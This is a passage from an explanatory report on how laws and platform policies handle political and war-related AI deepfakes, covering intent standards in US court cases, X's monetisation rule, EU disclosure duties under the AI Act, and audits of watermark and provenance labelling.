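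In June 2025 a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer on every charge, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* for the Associated Press. Juries give no reasons, so we cannot know whether the prosecution failed to prove intent. Kramer's lawyers also argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025). Jurors who accepted that argument could have acquitted him without deciding what he was trying to do. The case shows that Kramer's admission that he made the call was not enough to convict him, but it is weaker evidence that juries in general will believe a claim of good motives.

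The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, had already fined Kramer $6 million over the same calls. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) dates the fine to September 2024, and officials said after the verdict that it still stood. The agency relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which also requires intent: it forbids people to transmit false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. But the agency did not have to show that Kramer wanted anyone to miss the primary, or that the primary was a real election. The case centered on a false telephone number, which phone records can establish. The commissioners also decided the case themselves, without needing a unanimous jury, and applied the civil standard that a fact must be more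 likely than not.

A federal lawsuit by the League of Women Voters and several voters against Kramer and three telecoms companies relied even less on Kramer's state of mind. The plaintiffs sued partly under section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, which bans intimidating voters and contains no reference to the intimidator's purpose. Two of the companies signed a consent judgment in which, the League reports, they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", a statement about its likely effect. The third company settled too, and an order concerning Kramer then ended the League's case.

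### Why American lawmakers write in a state of mind

Legislators could avoid these difficulties by making it a crime to share a false clip of a candidate, regardless of intent. In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is an obstacle to such a law.

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. A federal law made that lie a crime even if it harmed nobody and earned the liar nothing. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that false statements lose First Amendment protection simply because they are false. The lies that the law has traditionally punished, such as fraud and perjury, usually also harm someone or benefit the liar.

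Justice Breyer's separate opinion, which Justice Kagan joined, matters even more for deepfake laws. Breyer read the statute as covering only people who knew their claim was false and wanted others to believe it. He still voted to strike it down because a narrower law could have achieved its purpose. A state therefore cannot make a ban on election lies constitutional just by requiring proof of knowledge and intent. Breyer also warned that prosecuting political lies is especially dangerous because a prosecution could itself change the result of an election, as it could under Minnesota's forfeiture rule.

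*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows why proof of the speaker's state of mind is still needed. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment by seven votes to two. The Constitution does not protect threats, but people who fear that others will take their words as threats may keep quiet about things they have a right to say. The state therefore had to prove that Counterman was at least reckless about whether his messages would come across as threats. The Court did not require proof of purpose, because that would have let too many real threats go unpunished. American courts had struck a similar balance decades earlier in libel cases, where a public official who sues must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly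 ignored whether it was true.

Requiring proof of intent protects people who share a deepfake because they believe it is real. A voter who believes the fake Connolly announcement and forwards it to a family group chat has helped to mislead people, but most of us would not want to punish that voter. If voters could be jailed for such mistakes, people would also hesitate to share real footage, especially surprising footage close to an election, which is sometimes the most important.

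Protecting honest sharers has a serious drawback, because they are often how a fake spreads. Minnesota's provision on injunctions allows relief only against somebody who is violating the law or about to, so a candidate has no claim under it against people who sincerely believe the clip. A candidate can, however, tell them that it is fake, and someone who goes on posting after seeing convincing proof has a much weaker claim to good faith.

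Minnesota seems to have moved toward *Counterman*. Its 2023 law covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that the item was a deepfake, which is close to a negligence standard. The Supreme Court decided *Counterman* a month after the legislature passed that law. A 2024 amendment replaced the phrase with "reckless disregard", according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Whether or not the ruling prompted the change, the new wording is easier to defend.

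### Minnesota's law in court

Christopher Kohls makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a fake campaign ad in which an AI-generated voice imitating Kamala Harris criticised her own candidacy. The title called it a parody, and a disclaimer said that sounds or visuals had been significantly edited or digitally generated. Musk shared the video on X without saying that it was a parody or that it had been edited or generated. Mary Franson, a Republican member of Minnesota's legislature, then shared Musk's post, also without a label. Kohls and Franson sued to block the law that September.

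In February 2026, three judges of the region's federal appeals court ruled in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026) that Kohls had no standing to sue, meaning no injury of his own that a court could remedy. Colloton's opinion reasoned that a video with a parody label is not a deepfake under the statute, because no reasonable person would take it as fact. Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person could believe the unlabelled version. Minnesota's officials had argued that nobody would believe the video even without a label, but their own expert had testified that viewers often cannot tell deepfakes from real footage. There was also evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator had thought the video realistic.

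Two people can therefore post the same clip and face different legal risks because of a label, although many people would expect the difference to depend on intent. Franson probably had no more desire than Kohls to fool anyone. On the remaining elements, a politician who knows that a video is fake and posts it against the other party's presidential candidate would struggle to deny wanting to influence an election.

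Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued in their request for a rehearing that the court misread the statute. They said that the definition depends only on how "realistic" the video is, with no exception for accompanying text, and that the word "parody" was in the title and not in the video. Their reading fits the text a little better, since the title disappears when someone copies the file. The court's reading is better for satirists who are willing to label their jokes, but people who want to deceive voters could exploit it by posting a video under an honest title and letting others remove the title. Evidence of that plan would be evidence of intent, but the first post would look innocent.

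None of this settled whether the law is constitutional. Franson had voted for the law in 2023, and she lost her request to block it immediately because she had waited sixteen months to ask. She argued that the delay should be counted from the 2024 amendment, but the court answered that the amendment "altered only the timing and penalty provisions". The court overlooked the change to a reckless disregard standard, but this is unlikely to have hurt Franson because the change narrowed the law.

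The court later denied a rehearing. The case is on hold for possible coordination with X's lawsuit, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) page. X's lawsuit has also moved slowly. The trial judge paused its free-speech claims during the Kohls appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X amended its complaint after losing on Section 230, and in September 2026 Ellison asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. By then, no court had decided whether Minnesota may punish the people its law does cover. Ellison's position is also slightly awkward for a defender of the law, because the more clearly the intent element excludes X, the less the law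 can do about the platform where voters see the fakes.

### The federal bill and the 2026 campaign

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S. 1213, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2025, would set a higher standard of knowledge for federal races. It would forbid "knowingly" distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media of a candidate in order to influence an election or raise funds. Courts usually read "knowingly" as applying to the facts that make an act wrongful, so the distributor would have to know that the material was a deceptive fake. Someone who only suspected this and shared it anyway could be reckless under Minnesota's law but would not violate the federal bill. The bill relies on lawsuits by the candidates shown, who would need clear and convincing evidence, which is less than proof beyond reasonable doubt but more than the FCC needed against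 Kramer. As in the state laws, requiring a purpose of influencing an election would exclude hardly anyone in a campaign.

No prosecution under the Texas or Minnesota law seems to have come out of the 2026 midterms. The most revealing dispute was in Montana. In the 60 days before voting begins, Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) restricts campaigns and committees from paying for election material that they "knew or should have known" is a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. The committee Accountability in State Government sent out mailers that used AI to depict Republican legislators with pride flags and oversized pronoun buttons, as a comment on their votes. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who opened an investigation.

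The knowledge standard was irrelevant here because the committee had ordered the images and knew what they were. A "should have known" rule matters only for someone less directly involved, such as a party office that pays to distribute another group's leaflet. The law's exemption for satire protected the committee. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release by the committee's lawyers, reports that Gallus found that the mailers "fall squarely" within definitions of satire and promised to dismiss all three complaints. Gallus did so the day before a federal judge was due to hear the committee's request to block the law.

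Judge Susan Watters still blocked the law on 16 September, but only for the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that the complaints gave them good reason to fear enforcement during the general election. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters found that the law restricted speech because of its content and viewpoint. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law too broad. Minnesota's intent element would hardly have narrowed it, since the mailers were campaign material meant to cost legislators votes. Requiring an intent to deceive would have excluded the mailers at once, without anyone having to decide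 what counts as satire. Instead, the first complaint came in April, and Gallus did not clear them until August, more than two months after the primary they were sent for.

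## When money is the trigger

Payment is much easier to prove than intent. A platform that shares revenue with its users knows which accounts it pays and how much, and a company that sells advertising can trace every ad to a customer. A rule that covers only paid or profitable media therefore avoids disputes like the one over why Steven Kramer made the Biden robocalls.

Money also gives people a reason to post fakes they otherwise have no interest in. A commercial-motive test easily covers the page owner who shares the fake withdrawal video for clicks, whom Google's and Texas's purpose tests might not cover. Profit is poor evidence of intent to deceive, because newspapers and comedians also earn money from what they publish. It is better evidence that someone had a reason not to care whether a clip was true.

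American law provides another reason. The First Amendment gives commercial speech (roughly, speech that proposes a sale) less protection than political speech, and governments may ban misleading advertising outright. But speech does not become commercial just because somebody paid for it. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which set the rule on libelling public officials, the Supreme Court gave full protection to a paid newspaper advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King. So a state cannot weaken the protection of a political deepfake merely by showing that someone paid for it. Platforms have more freedom, since the First Amendment binds only governments and X can choose whom it pays.

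### X's rule on war videos

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and AI-generated footage of the war soon filled social media. On 3 March Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a rule for users in X's revenue-sharing programme, in a post that 404 Media (2026) reproduced. Mercante (2026) explains in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that users could join the programme with a premium subscription, 500 verified followers and five million impressions in three months, and could earn money even by recycling other people's posts.

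The rule works as follows:

1. A creator in the programme posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it.
2. X learns of the video from a Community Note, which is a correction that users write and other users rate, or from metadata and other signals left by a generative tool.
3. X suspends the creator's payouts for 90 days.
4. If the creator does it again, X stops the payouts permanently.

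The video can stay online throughout, and the creator can keep posting. The rule applies only to creators who earn money, and those who label the video comply and keep earning. The creator's purpose and knowledge don't matter, so somebody who mistakes another person's fake for news loses the same 90 days of payouts as the person who made it. Minnesota could not convict anyone for that mistake, but a lost payout is a far lighter penalty than a criminal record.

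Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) describes the rule as X's first requirement to disclose AI content. X also launched a "Made with AI" label, as EMARKETER's *X adds paid partnership labels for creators* reports, so creators have an official way to comply.

According to Pavithran's *New rules revealed*, X stopped the revenue-sharing programme in September 2026 because the incentives had become "misaligned", as its head of creators put it. The replacement pays for original work. It keeps the war-video rule with the same penalties, according to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*.

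YouTube allows AI-generated videos but does not pay all the creators who make them (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). In December it stopped paying for AI-generated music, saying it wanted to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans" (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). That aim concerns quality and has little to do with whether anyone is fooled.

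### How much a creator stands to lose

Bier said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI war videos were trying to "game monetization", according to a BBC Verify report that MyJoyOnline republished. X can see who collects its payouts, so the claim carries some weight. But X has not published the evidence, and it had just chosen a remedy that works only if most posters want its money.

X's payments to creators look small. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, estimated for the BBC that X pays $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users. Graham called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for creators in the programme, but at those rates they would need a very large number of views to earn much. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) covers two coordinated networks, with 41 accounts in total,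 whose posts gained about 1.14 billion views in the first month of the war. Even if every view had counted as a verified impression, which is a large overestimate, X would have owed them roughly $9,000 to $14,000 in total, or at most about $330 per account on average.

That may be a decent income for one person running dozens of accounts somewhere with a low cost of living, but losing it is not much of a threat to someone already rich. The businessman Grant Cardone shared an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire and ignored Bier's request to label it, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*. A post that an Agence France-Presse report describes in the same terms had more than two million views. At Graham's rates, those views were worth $24 at most.

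The threat of suspension works best on established creators, who stand to lose three months of steady income. A new account loses almost nothing.

### Whether the triggers work

Silverman and Mantzarlis tested how many fakes Community Notes would catch by looking at notes on X posts with unlabelled or misleading AI images and videos of the war. Other users had rated 11 of the notes helpful enough for X to display them, and those posts had over 36 million views. At least 38 more notes had too few ratings to appear, and their posts had 47 million views. Notes would therefore have flagged fewer than a quarter of the posts, though these had more than two-fifths of the views. The sample includes still images, which the rule does not cover. It also ends the day before Bier's announcement, so it measures how good the trigger is but cannot show how X has used it.

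The rate is low because X shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. This rule protects creators from hostile campaigns, but it makes notes scarce on divisive subjects such as war.

A company can move its own moderators to a crisis, but it cannot do the same with the volunteers who write and rate notes. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* counted more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI after the war began, and found that the share of all notes rated helpful had been falling. Some of those 5,000 notes may have been wrong, because people sometimes dismiss inconvenient real footage as AI. A mistaken note that enough users endorsed could cost an honest creator three months' pay, although X allows appeals.

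Metadata does not depend on volunteers, but a creator can easily remove it. A creator who removes it and avoids a note faces no penalty under the rule as Bier described it, unless X detects another signal.

X did not respond when Agence France-Presse asked how many accounts had lost payouts, according to Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* (2026). The only removal count to emerge is for a different offence, posting stolen content. Qué!'s *X expulsa a 4.000 creadores de su programa de pagos* (2026) reports that X expelled about 4,000 creators from the programme for this in July, using its chatbot Grok to help find the copies.

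The outside evidence is discouraging but indirect. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that unlabelled AI videos of captured American soldiers and downed jets had gained millions of views. X later removed many of the accounts in the two networks, but ISD could not tell whether X knew the accounts were connected. Nobody outside X can say how many fakes the threat of suspension prevented.

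### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not apply to the great majority of users, who are outside the programme. It covers AI videos of armed conflict but not AI photographs or videos of other subjects, so someone who posted a fake of a candidate quitting an election would face no penalty under it. It also does not cover deception without AI. 404 Media notes that people have for years passed off clips from the military video game *Arma 3* as footage of each new war, and that the government of Pakistan once did so.

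X's other payment terms partly close this last gap. A post earns nothing if it is misleading, if it has a helpful Community Note or if the user has only re-uploaded someone else's material. An old clip of a real bombing with a false caption would usually fail at least one of these tests. X can also remove the person who posted it from the programme, temporarily or permanently, because members must post "original and authentic content". But that penalty depends on how severe X thinks the violation is, while an unlabelled AI video brings a fixed 90 days without pay. It is hard to justify this difference by the harm done, since the old clip misleads viewers about the war just as much.

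Hacked accounts are another problem. In *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, Tress quotes Bier as saying that one man in Pakistan ran 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. All 31 were hacked, and they were renamed on 27 February, the day before the strikes began, with names such as "Iran War Monitor". A hacker who has another account ready loses very little when payouts to one are suspended, and the real owner may get the account back with its payouts still suspended.

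### Advertisements

An advertiser has a product, a budget and an account in its own name, so there is less need to ask about its purpose. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), dated 10 November, govern tools that generate ads and can adapt them to a user's conversation with ChatGPT. Advertisers may not use "an unauthorized digital replica, voice, likeness, endorsement" of another person, falsely suggest that somebody endorses them, or distribute misleading synthetic media. None of these clauses contains a phrase like Google's "in order to deceive". The ban on replicas applies when the person has not consented, and the ban on synthetic media applies when the ad itself is misleading.

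OpenAI requires advertisers to disclose AI content wherever the law or OpenAI's policies call for it. Advertisers are also responsible for the accuracy of generated ads and must cover legal claims that arise from them. Because the tools can apply new versions of an ad automatically, a company may be responsible for an ad that none of its staff has seen, though it can avoid this by turning the automatic tools off.

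The ban on replicas resembles the right of publicity, which in many American states lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a law of this kind. New York's disclosure law for synthetic performers in advertisements addresses a different problem. A generated actor may resemble no real person, so the advertiser has nobody to ask for permission, and the obvious alternative is to tell viewers.

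Laws of both kinds have to settle what happens when an advertiser did not know its ad contained AI-generated media. An agency might deliver an ad with a cloned voice to a client who never asked how it was made. If a law requires actual knowledge, clients have a reason not to ask. Without that requirement, they have to investigate every ad they buy, which a supermarket chain can afford more easily than a corner shop. OpenAI's terms impose the stricter rule by contract.

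Payment also makes wrongdoers easier to pursue. Silverman and Mantzarlis report that Meta sued four advertisers, from Brazil, China and Vietnam, that had impersonated celebrities and brands in scams. They also describe a bipartisan Senate bill that would ban highly realistic digital impersonations made with intent to defraud people of money or other valuables. The bill depends on purpose as well as money, so a comedian who earned advertising revenue from an impression would not break it.

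### People who are not in it for the money

Political campaigns spend money but do not sell anything. X does not admit political organisations to its payment programme, so it cannot withhold payouts from a campaign that posts a deepfake. Rules triggered by buying an advertisement do apply to campaigns. Meta and Google both have disclosure rules for political ads, but these apply only when a campaign buys an ad. If Dan Patrick's campaign had put its "taxes" video on its own page and let supporters spread it, the advertising rules would not have applied, although other rules on AI content might have.

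Legislatures can also make spending the trigger, as Montana did when it restricted campaigns and committees from paying for election deepfakes. Payment made it easy to establish who was behind the mailers, but the law was still subject to strict scrutiny.

States that spread propaganda may not be seeking profit. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) notes that official accounts now openly share false content about the war. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a fabricated satellite image that exaggerated the damage to an American naval base in Bahrain. X excludes government accounts from payouts, so a rule about payouts cannot deter them, but X can still act on accounts that pay it. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than two dozen paid premium accounts belonging to Iranian officials and state media, and X removed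 the blue checkmarks from some.

It is often unclear whether a poster wants money or influence. ISD could not determine which motivated the two networks it studied, even after mapping their reposts and account histories. X's rule avoids this problem because it applies to anyone in the programme, whatever their motive.

Satirists, by contrast, may earn money without wanting to fool anyone. A rule against profiting from deepfakes would apply to a professional comedian but not to an amateur telling the same joke. X's rule is less strict because creators can keep the money if they label the video. But it has no exception for satire, or even for obvious cartoons, so an AI sketch about two generals arguing over a tank would need a label if it counts as a video of armed conflict.

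An unpaid post can do as much harm as an advertisement. The same fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, and viewers could not tell which posters stood to gain. One person who shared a fake Tel Aviv video said it reflected what Gaza had endured, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *X cracks down on users who post trivial and misleading AI content* (2026). Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, shared an AI image of the bodies of Iranian girls and said, "The picture is not the issue: the facts are." Her official standing probably made the image more believable than any payment could.

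### Moving the money

People can avoid a commercial trigger by collecting the money elsewhere. Silverman and Mantzarlis describe Instagram accounts for AI-generated influencers that posted fake photos with celebrities such as Cristiano Ronaldo to attract followers, then sent those followers to pages on another site, Fanvue, that sold synthetic explicit content. The accounts could profit from the fakes without being paid by Instagram. Meta removed at least a dozen of the accounts after Silverman reported on the scheme.

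A sponsor can also pay a creator directly. X now has a "Paid Partnership" label that creators apply themselves, which should help them follow federal advertising rules, according to Engadget's *X adds ‘Paid Partnership’ labels so users can more easily identify ads*. Many creators leave such labels off because they want a promotion to look spontaneous. A campaign could pay an influencer to post a deepfake as a personal opinion, and the post would look ordinary to the platform. A court could demand the bank records, but only after someone became suspicious and sued.

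Using several accounts is even simpler. One account in the networks ISD described, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021, and new accounts appeared as X removed old ones. X now requires creators to verify their identity before it pays them. This should make it harder to return under another name, as long as X checks new applicants against the people it has suspended.

Identity checks do not help if the account that posts the fake never asks for payment. An unpaid account could post an unlabelled fake war video, and a paid account could then earn money by commenting on it, since X treats commentary as original work. X's published rule penalises users who "post" the video, but it is unclear from the rule whether quoting someone else's post counts.

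## Disclosure rules and whether they are obeyed

X's rule on war videos requires labels only from creators X pays. Other disclosure rules apply to AI companies, advertisers, campaigns or everyone who uploads a video, whether or not anyone is paid.

Disclosure rules are attractive because an enforcer does not have to prove anyone's purpose or predict any harm. In the case of Steven Kramer's Biden robocalls, an enforcer would only have had to play the call and confirm that it contained no notice that the voice was synthetic. The remedy is also mild, because a speaker who adds a label can usually still reach the same audience.

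A missing label breaks a rule only if the content needed one, and that depends on how it was made. Kramer admitted using a fake voice, but most people who post fakes do not admit it. Viewers often can no longer tell by looking whether a file is fake, so an enforcer needs other evidence of where it came from.

### Who must disclose, and where

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark. Deployers, who use those systems professionally, must tell people when they are seeing or hearing a deepfake. Platforms require similar disclosure from uploaders.

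| Who | What they disclose | Where | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, under the AI Act | Output that its system generates or substantially alters | Inside the file | Anyone with the right detector |
| Professional user, under the AI Act | Deepfakes | On the content, by the time people first meet it | The whole audience |
| Professional user whose work is evidently artistic or satirical | That the work contains deepfakes | Anywhere suitable that does not spoil the work | The whole audience |
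| YouTube creator | "Altered or synthetic" content | A declaration at upload, which YouTube usually shows in the description | Viewers who open the description |
| TikTok creator | AI-generated content | A switch at posting, which puts a label on the video | Every viewer |

The Act's definition of "deep fake" covers objects, places and events as well as people, so an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire counts. Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July extend the definition to things that could plausibly exist, but not to a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

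Under the guidelines, the test is whether the content would look authentic to the people likely to see it, regardless of whether the deployer intended to deceive them. It can be enough that children or elderly viewers would be fooled. Article 50 therefore still requires a prediction about whether viewers would believe the clip, but not about what they would do next.

The disclosure duty has large gaps when applied to the fake video of a candidate withdrawing from an election. A consultant who generates the clip for a rival campaign must label it, and so must a page owner who regularly earns money from making such clips. A private citizen who makes it at home and posts it on social media does not have to, because the guidelines list this as personal use outside the Act. People who only pass on a clip that someone else generated do not have to label it either. A platform that only hosts other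 people's fakes is not a deployer, though the Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve labels.

A client that hires an advertising agency and leaves it to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer, so the agency has the duty to disclose. OpenAI's advertising terms instead hold the advertiser responsible.

Satirists get a lighter duty, but only if viewers can see that the work is satire. Under the guidelines, this depends on the work's style, where it is published and what the audience expects. If a deepfake is partly informative and partly creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. A comedian's sketch of a candidate quitting the race would probably qualify on a comedy programme, but might not as a bare clip in a news feed. The comedian has to consider only the foreseeable audience, and does not break the rule if someone later reposts the sketch to people who don't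 realise it is satire.

### The dates and the code

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a late amendment to the Act, gave providers of AI systems already on the market by that date until 2 December to start marking their output. The extension did not cover labelling deepfakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that nobody has to label content generated before August. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

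The law leaves the technical details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the law, while others must show compliance another way.

AI companies that sign must normally mark each image, video or audio file with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the drafters thought neither was enough alone. The companies must also give the public a free way to detect the marks. Deployers who sign agree to put an icon with the letters "AI" on the content itself, where people will notice it without clicking. In a video, the icon appears at the beginning and, where possible, at intervals, since some viewers will see only part of it. An audio-only deepfake begins with a spoken disclaimer.

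For satire and art, the icon can go beside the video or in the accompanying notes. This keeps the label from spoiling the joke, but it is lost when somebody copies only the clip. The same problem came up in Minnesota over the title of Christopher Kohls's Harris parody.

### Political ads and platform rules

Many American states require the sponsors of political ads that contain deceptive synthetic media to say so in the ad. This rule works well for campaign ads, because the ad usually names its sponsor and shows whether the sponsor complied. Under such a law, the dispute over Dan Patrick's "taxes" video would have been about whether the disclaimer was there, unless the law exempted parody. Legislators have a reason to exempt it, since a federal court has ruled against compulsory labels on parody. A duty on sponsors does not bind supporters who post a ten-second clip of an ad without its disclaimer.

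YouTube and TikTok ask everyone who uploads a video, paid or not, to declare AI content. According to Gulf News' *An AI wrote this (sort of)*, if a creator fails to do so, both platforms can remove the video, YouTube can suspend the creator from its revenue-sharing programme, and TikTok can restrict the account. YouTube normally puts its label in the description, but shows it on the player itself for sensitive subjects.

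Self-declaration works only if the platform has a way to catch people who don't declare. YouTube also adds labels when a creator has used its own AI tools or when a file's provenance data show that the whole video is AI-made. In May 2026 it began to detect and label other undeclared AI video automatically, according to The Washington Times (2026). Creators can change an automatic label they think is wrong, unless it is based on YouTube's own tools or on metadata. This protects people whose real footage is mislabelled, but it also lets creators remove correct labels from fakes. Meta relies on users' declarations for video too, and the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (2026) criticises it for relying on them too heavily.

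### How provenance data works

Provenance data are meant to establish a file's origin without anyone having to trust the person who posted it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It works roughly like this:

1. When a tool generates an image, it writes a record into the file's metadata, such as the name of the tool and the fact that AI made the image.
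2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image's contents, and adds that to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. Software that opens the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the image or the record, the two no longer match.

The signature makes the record hard to forge, but anybody can delete it. What remains is an ordinary image with no history.

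An invisible watermark is part of the image, so it is harder to remove. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes several ways to make one, including making tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture and hiding a pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts. People see nothing unusual, but a detector that knows the pattern can find it. Google's version is called SynthID.

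OpenAI already used C2PA metadata, and in 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images generated with its tools. OpenAI says the watermark can survive a screenshot, while the metadata can hold more information. It also released a preview of a public checking tool. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs and Nvidia among Google's other SynthID partners.

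A company's mark in a file is good evidence that the company's tool made or edited it, but a missing mark is evidence of very little, since the file may be genuine, may have lost its mark or may come from a tool that never added one. Most companies' detectors recognise only output from the company's own tools, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try several.

### Where the chain breaks

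A file can lose its mark before anyone posts it, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. In a test by The Decoder, a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its metadata when the user pressed the download button but lost it when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as".

Rijsbosch and colleagues note that platforms also often strip metadata automatically from uploaded files to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A user who follows every rule may therefore publish a file with no record of its history.

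Watermarks are more durable, but detectors still miss some of them. The EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, reviewed the detectors that technology companies released up to the summer of 2026. SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. In a Reuters test, Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. OpenAI's public tool checked still images and audio but not video.

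Visible logos are the easiest marks to remove. OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025 with a moving logo on its videos, and Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that tutorials on removing it appeared within a week. An invisible mark can remain after the logo is removed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave Google's Gemini five Google-made images without their visible watermarks, and Gemini identified all five as AI-generated.

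Many tools never add a mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 8%. They did the work before the EU's rules applied, so the low figures are not evidence of lawbreaking. But a person who wanted an unmarked picture had many tools to choose from, because the companies' customers often want images that don't look artificial.

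Even when C2PA data reach a platform intact, viewers may never see them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use them only internally.

The EU code does not fully close these gaps. Its signatories must try to preserve metadata when their AI systems edit a file, but platforms are only "encouraged" to do so when they publish one. California has gone further with a law, signed in October 2025, that requires large platforms to make available any information they have that could show a file is AI-made.

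### What the audits found

Several groups have tested how well labelling works by posting synthetic media themselves or by examining what others had posted.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms over three weeks | 169 labelled, about a third |
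| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | From 14% labelled on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| AI Forensics, 2025 | Synthetic imagery in TikTok and Instagram search results | About half labelled on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a careful test of one fake video. The reporters confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, the C2PA record, before they uploaded it with each platform's default settings. All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to read, and the notice didn't mention AI. One video cannot give a reliable failure rate, but the same result on all eight platforms is unlikely to be chance.

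Indicator's first audit was much larger. Its reporters posted AI-generated media to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of the posts. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with material from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The result depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry. Meta AI's images appeared to have no C2PA metadata, although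 Meta helps to run the coalition behind that standard. The system can work when the tool adds the mark and the platform reads it, and most of the failures seem to result from choices about investment rather than limits of the technology.

These audits probably overstate how often platforms label deliberate fakes. The reporters used well-known tools, whose companies have promised to mark their output, and did not try to hide anything. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a different tool.

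The evidence from posts by ordinary users is thinner. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, found only 13 synthetic posts in its Instagram results, so its 23% labelled amounts to three posts. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers 12,315 videos. It finds that TikTok left many AI videos unlabelled, while YouTube Shorts used labels more freely, often on videos that did not meet YouTube's own criteria.

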